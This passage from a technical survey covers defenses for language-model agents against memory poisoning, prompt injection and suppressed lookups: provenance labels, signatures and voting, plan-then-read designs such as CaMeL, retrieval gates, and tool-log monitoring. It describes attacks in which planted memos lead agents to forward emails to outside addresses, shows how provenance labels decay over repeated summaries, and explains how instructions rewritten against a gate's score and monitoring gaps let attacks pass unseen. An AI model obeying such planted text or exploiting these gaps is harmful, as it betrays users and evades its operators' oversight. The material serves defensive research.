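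Ordinary text matching linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to their originals but none of the reworded copies. A second detector compares the names, dates and numbers in two reports, since a reworded copy usually keeps them while independent reporting adds new ones. It detected 91% of the copies that phi4 had reworded, but it linked only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had written different articles from the same source.

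Adding more agents doesn't make their judgments independent if they all read the same material. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), several agents sharing a feed still accepted a rumor more than half the time when the system took a majority vote or had a judge review the original material.

Removing copies doesn't help when separate sources coordinate on a lie without copying each other. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, who describe the problem as unsolved, phi4 accepted 60% of such lies whether or not copies were filtered out. A developer can avoid some of these attacks by choosing a source that attackers can't write to. For example, the shop's agent can confirm the return period for a laptop with one query to the shop's own policy database and no web search, provided that outsiders can't edit the database.

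## Recording where information came from and monitoring lookups

Even if outsiders can't edit the shop's database, the shop's agent reads their emails and web pages and may save what it reads. Some defenses assume that the agent will sometimes treat false content as true, and limit what that content can make it do. The software can apply these limits only if it tracks where each piece of information came from.

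### Labels on memory entries

Suppose a supplier's email gives a new bank account number. The agent includes the number in a weekly summary, which it saves to memory. A month later, an employee asks the agent to pay the supplier. A digital signature on the summary would prove only that the agent wrote it, not that the account number came from an outsider's email.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, describe a system that keeps track of this origin:

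1. When the agent saves something, the software labels it by source. Something the user wrote is trusted, and an outside email or web page is external. The software also signs the entry, so nobody can change the label unnoticed.

2. When the agent writes a new entry, the software records which earlier entries were in its context and how strongly each influenced the new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new entry takes the least trusted label among the entries whose influence exceeds a threshold τ.

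3. When the agent recalls the entry, the software checks the signature and shows the label with the text.

4. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, a gate checks where each important input came from. The agent may use the summary to answer a question about the supplier, but the summary can't authorize the account number for a payment.

In scripted tests of three memory attacks, signatures alone stopped one and the full system stopped all three. The scripts fixed the agent's actions, so these tests show only that the mechanism works as designed. When GPT-5.3-Codex chose the agent's actions, the agent carried out the harmful one in 5 of 20 trials without a defense and in none with the labels.

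The gate can be selective because it checks individual inputs. In 13 test actions that mixed trusted and untrusted information, it blocked every value the attacker supplied and still completed 9 actions, sometimes by substituting a value from a trusted record. A simpler rule, which blocks sensitive actions whenever untrusted text is in the context, completed none.

The label can get lost if the agent summarizes its own summaries. Suppose the measured influence is 0.9 at the first step and falls by 30% at each later one. By the fifth step it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. That is below τ = 0.3, so the software drops the label and treats the entry as trusted. It also treats the entry as trusted if it never recorded the link to the email. A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded origin, but it also blocked one of four legitimate workflows.

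These labels offer more protection against induced lookups than against suppressed ones. The gate can treat a request to an outside server as sensitive and block it. If a false note makes the agent skip a search, the gate has no call to check. A developer would need a different rule, such as not letting an external entry replace a required check. Ouyang and Hou did not test such a rule.

### Signatures and voting

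Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, tested signature checks against attacks that planted false company policies in an agent's memory. When the attacker wrote directly to the database, the entries had no valid signature, and the checks cut the attack success rate (the share of answers that stated the false policy) from 93–100% to zero. When the attacker used the system as an ordinary user, the agent signed the false entries itself, and the success rate was still 93–100%.

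For those attacks, Sharma adds a vote. The software retrieves 20 entries, draws five at random and has the model answer from them, then repeats this until it has five answers. A judge model classifies each answer, and the system returns one from the most common class. A single false entry has a 5 in 20 chance of being in each draw. In the worst case, the attacker wins whenever the entry is in at least three of the five:

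10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 10.4%

The measured rate was 8.0%, but it rose to 37.8% when the memory held only 11 entries and to 92.7% when three of 13 entries were false. The vote therefore depends on true entries greatly outnumbering false ones. It also needs ten model calls per question instead of one, and correct answers to ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%.

One defense generates an answer with memory and another without it, then discards the memory if the two conflict. It let through 3.8% of attacks in the same setting, but it offers no worst-case guarantee. An agent could look up the policy when the answers conflict, but Sharma's experiment didn't include that option.

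### Planning before reading

Another approach separates the model that chooses actions from the text that might mislead it. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced the best-known version, CaMeL, in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program that lists the tool calls. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and web pages and fills in the program's variables. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may see it, and the software checks that record before a call uses the value.

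An instruction in an email therefore can't add a lookup to the program or remove one. For the same reason, legitimate work that depends on what the agent reads is harder. Most tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Kairos* (2026) compares CaMeL with an undefended agent that uses the same model. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) tests a successor that also keeps the labels on results stored for later requests, both with and without the label checks.

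| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without the defense or checks | Tasks completed with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, under attack | 0.4% | 72.0% | 37.0% |
| SPA, separate requests | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA, linked requests | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

In each case the defense prevented nearly all attacks but reduced the number of tasks the agent completed by almost half. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result for CaMeL, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. However, the loss in completed tasks varies greatly with the model. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reproduces results in which CaMeL completed 74.3% of travel tasks with o4-mini and 1.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

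Girrens and Wang attribute most of SPA's losses to legitimate tasks that need outside data, such as paying the amount on an invoice. The label checks reject such a plan because the amount comes from an untrusted document. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a system that lets the program explicitly approve outside data for a particular use, although an attacker could exploit each approval. The system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL, which completed 18 of 48 with its policy checks on.

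For lookups, a fixed plan's main weakness is the decision to stop searching. The shop's agent might plan to search for a battery recall until the reading model reports that it has an answer. A forged page can make that model report "no recall", which ends the search as planned. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) states more generally that the reading model can't trigger a tool call but can give a wrong answer, which the plan then uses. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. Its version writes every branch of the plan before the agent sees the screen and adds a second check on what the reading model reports.

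Stored results create a similar problem. SPA's planner may reuse a false result instead of searching, based only on a description such as "return period for laptops." The planner doesn't see the result's contents, so it wouldn't read a claim there that a search is unnecessary. SPA is built to reuse results based on their descriptions, and with the label checks on, it retrieved an available earlier result in 89.9% of the cases that called for one. The label would still keep a false result from authorizing a sensitive action, but it might not keep a wrong answer from reaching the user.

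Some designs keep the ordinary agent loop and track labels as it runs. Once the agent reads something untrusted, its whole context counts as untrusted, and the software may then refuse every sensitive action. In *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026), a temporary copy of the agent reads such material and can return only a value from a fixed list. For the recall, the list might be "recalled", "not recalled" and "unclear". In the researchers' tests, the protected agent completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. The researchers note that a hostile page can still make the copy choose a false value.

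Someone also has to assign the labels. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) had to add them to AgentDojo's unlabeled data before testing its system. A company can label its own databases and mailboxes, but on the open web nearly every page would be labeled untrusted, so the label wouldn't help an agent tell an accurate page from a forged one.

### Screening passages before the model reads them

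A retrieval gate is meant to remove hostile passages before they reach the model. Ghadamyari and Habibi (2026), in *Decision Models as Retrieval Gates Against Injection and Pollution*, tested a gate built on a small model that returns scores instead of text. The small model estimates whether each passage gives instructions to an AI and whether someone wrote it as filler or to mislead.

The first test used forum pages with planted instructions. In 986 cases, the retriever returned the hostile page:

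| Defense | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Only a prompt telling the model to ignore instructions in the pages | 27.9% |
| Also removing hidden text, standardizing characters and asking for citations | 13.6% |
| Also the gate | 5.7% |

The gate took 76 milliseconds per passage and wrongly removed 4 of 186 harmless passages that contained instructions for human readers. A large language model judge let through 0.4% of attacks but wrongly removed 18.3% of those harmless passages.

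With all the defenses in place, 56 attacks still got through. Removing hidden text had stopped every attack that relied on it, so most of the instructions that reached the gate were in plain view. Standardizing characters made one kind of attack more successful. Its instructions contained invisible characters that also garbled them for the model, and only 1 of 109 worked before the software removed those characters, compared with 35 afterward.

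The researchers also let an attacker see the gate's score and rewrite each instruction up to eight times. All 200 rewritten pages ended up with low scores, but only 3.5% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 6.5% for the original instructions. Instructions reworded so that they no longer looked like instructions to an AI were also less likely to work.

In the second test, two thirds of the available pages were misleading clickbait. Accuracy was 84% without the clickbait and 28% with it. Filtering the ten retrieved pages left an average of 0.8 pages per question, and accuracy was 23%. Filtering all the candidates before choosing the top ten restored accuracy to 83%. A filter that runs after the top ten are chosen can therefore leave a completed lookup with almost no pages. The agent should at least be told that the filter removed pages, so that it can search again instead of treating the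 lack of evidence as an answer.

A calm, well-written lie may lack a recognizable style, unlike clickbait. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) tested a planted document that looked like an internal compliance memo and contained instructions for the agent to copy its emails to an outside address. Small filters at the retrieval stage didn't flag it, although three frontier models did. Filters on the user's request didn't check it because it arrived through retrieval.

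Removing the agent's tool for recalling memories stopped this attack in eight of nine models in the main experiment. On a hosted service, however, three models searched the document collection instead, found the planted memo, which contained the same false rule as the poisoned memory, and followed it in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs.

### What a tool log shows

Since some attacks get past every filter, operators also need to watch what their agents do. In the study that included the store-content test, Leong examined whether a log of tool calls is enough to detect memory poisoning and found that it depends on how the agent gets its memories.

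In some systems, the model calls a memory tool, and the log records the call. If an attacker's address is available only through that tool, the agent has to read it from memory before sending anything there. A memory read followed by a send appeared in the log for all 289 successful attacks in which the address was available only that way. In other systems, including those Yang and colleagues tested, the surrounding software retrieves memories and adds them to the context. In the systems they tested, this happens before every session. The model makes no call, so the tool log doesn't record the memory that influenced it. In Leong's tests of such systems, attacks succeeded 50% to 82% of the time without leaving the read-then-send sequence in the log.

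Operators can fix this by having the software record its own retrievals as separate events. Common logging standards already support this, according to Leong.

Even with better logs, monitoring raises false alarms because useful agents also read their memory before sending an email. A detector that looked for this sequence flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions in tests with 13 models. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be real. Checking the recipient didn't help much. A rule against outside addresses flagged all 129 legitimate emails to people outside the company, and combining the two checks still flagged 45%.

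### Why most alarms are false

The low precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) follows from how rare attacks are. If a is the share of sessions that are attacks, d the share of attacks the detector catches and f the share of harmless sessions it flags, then

precision = d × a / (d × a + f × (1 − a))

Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 sessions a day, 100 of them attacks, and a detector catches 90. With invented false-alarm rates:

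| Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms | Real alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,970 | 90 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 495 | 90 | 15.4% |
| 1% | 99 | 90 | 47.6% |

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a person who spends two minutes on each alarm needs 19.5 hours to review one day's alarms. Even at 1%, more than half the alarms are false. If only 10 of the 10,000 sessions were attacks, only about 8% of the alarms at the 1% rate would be real. A detector with this accuracy might be useful for choosing which sessions to check again automatically, but not for blocking sessions.

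### Detecting a lookup that didn't happen

A monitor can examine an email to an unfamiliar address, but a suppressed lookup leaves no event to examine. Because most sessions without a lookup are harmless, the monitor needs criteria for when the agent should have made one.

Suppose that attacks suppress a lookup in 100 of the shop's 10,000 sessions, and that another 6,000 sessions contain no lookup for ordinary reasons. An alarm for every session without a lookup catches all the attacks, but only 100 of the 6,100 alarms are real, a precision of 1.6%. Now suppose the shop requires a database query for questions about its policies. Such questions come up in 2,000 sessions, including all 100 attacked ones, and the agent skips the query in 3% of the other 1,900. An alarm for each missing query produces 100 real alarms and 57 false ones, which raises precision to 64%. Precision improves only because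 the detector now ignores sessions that didn't need a query.

The operator could instead learn from past sessions how often the agent usually checks. If it normally skips the query for 3% of 200 daily questions about returns, or about 6 a day, then 20 skips in a day would be very unusual. But a new model or a changed tool could also cause such an increase. *Experience Rot* showed that legitimate experience also makes agents search much less, so the expected number of lookups falls as memory grows. A rule based on the task doesn't drift this way, though someone has to write it. For questions that no rule covers, a list of claims that need evidence, like the one HALT produces, could indicate when to expect a lookup.

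Ordinary logs lack much of the information a monitor would need. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* that logs record events such as tool calls but seldom show how the context led to a decision. They propose a graph that links each action to the inputs, memories and reasoning behind it, and they used this graph to reconstruct four attack scenarios in OpenClaw. They don't report how often the graph would detect an attack or raise a false alarm. A suppressed lookup might appear in such a graph as an answer that depends on a memory entry and has no link to a current source.

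For each request, a log that could reveal missing lookups would include:

- the type of task, and any rule that required a check;

- the tools the agent could use, and whether the relevant source was working and held an answer;

- every memory entry in the context, with its label and whether the model or the software retrieved it;

- each lookup, including any results that a gate removed;

- what ended the search: the model's own decision, a cap or a cached answer;

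- the evidence behind each important claim in the answer.

The model's written reasoning can add to this record but can't replace it, because models sometimes write one thing and do another.

Even with a complete log, the operator has to rerun a request without a suspect memory entry to find out whether that entry suppressed a lookup. Rerunning every session would take a lot of computation, but a random sample can reveal a widespread attack. If 100 of 6,100 sessions without a lookup are attacks, a sample of 100 has about an 81% chance of including at least one. If the attacker has poisoned one customer's memory and affected a single session, the chance is less than 2%. Random checks are unlikely to find such a narrowly targeted attack, so a costly action such as a large refund needs its own required check.
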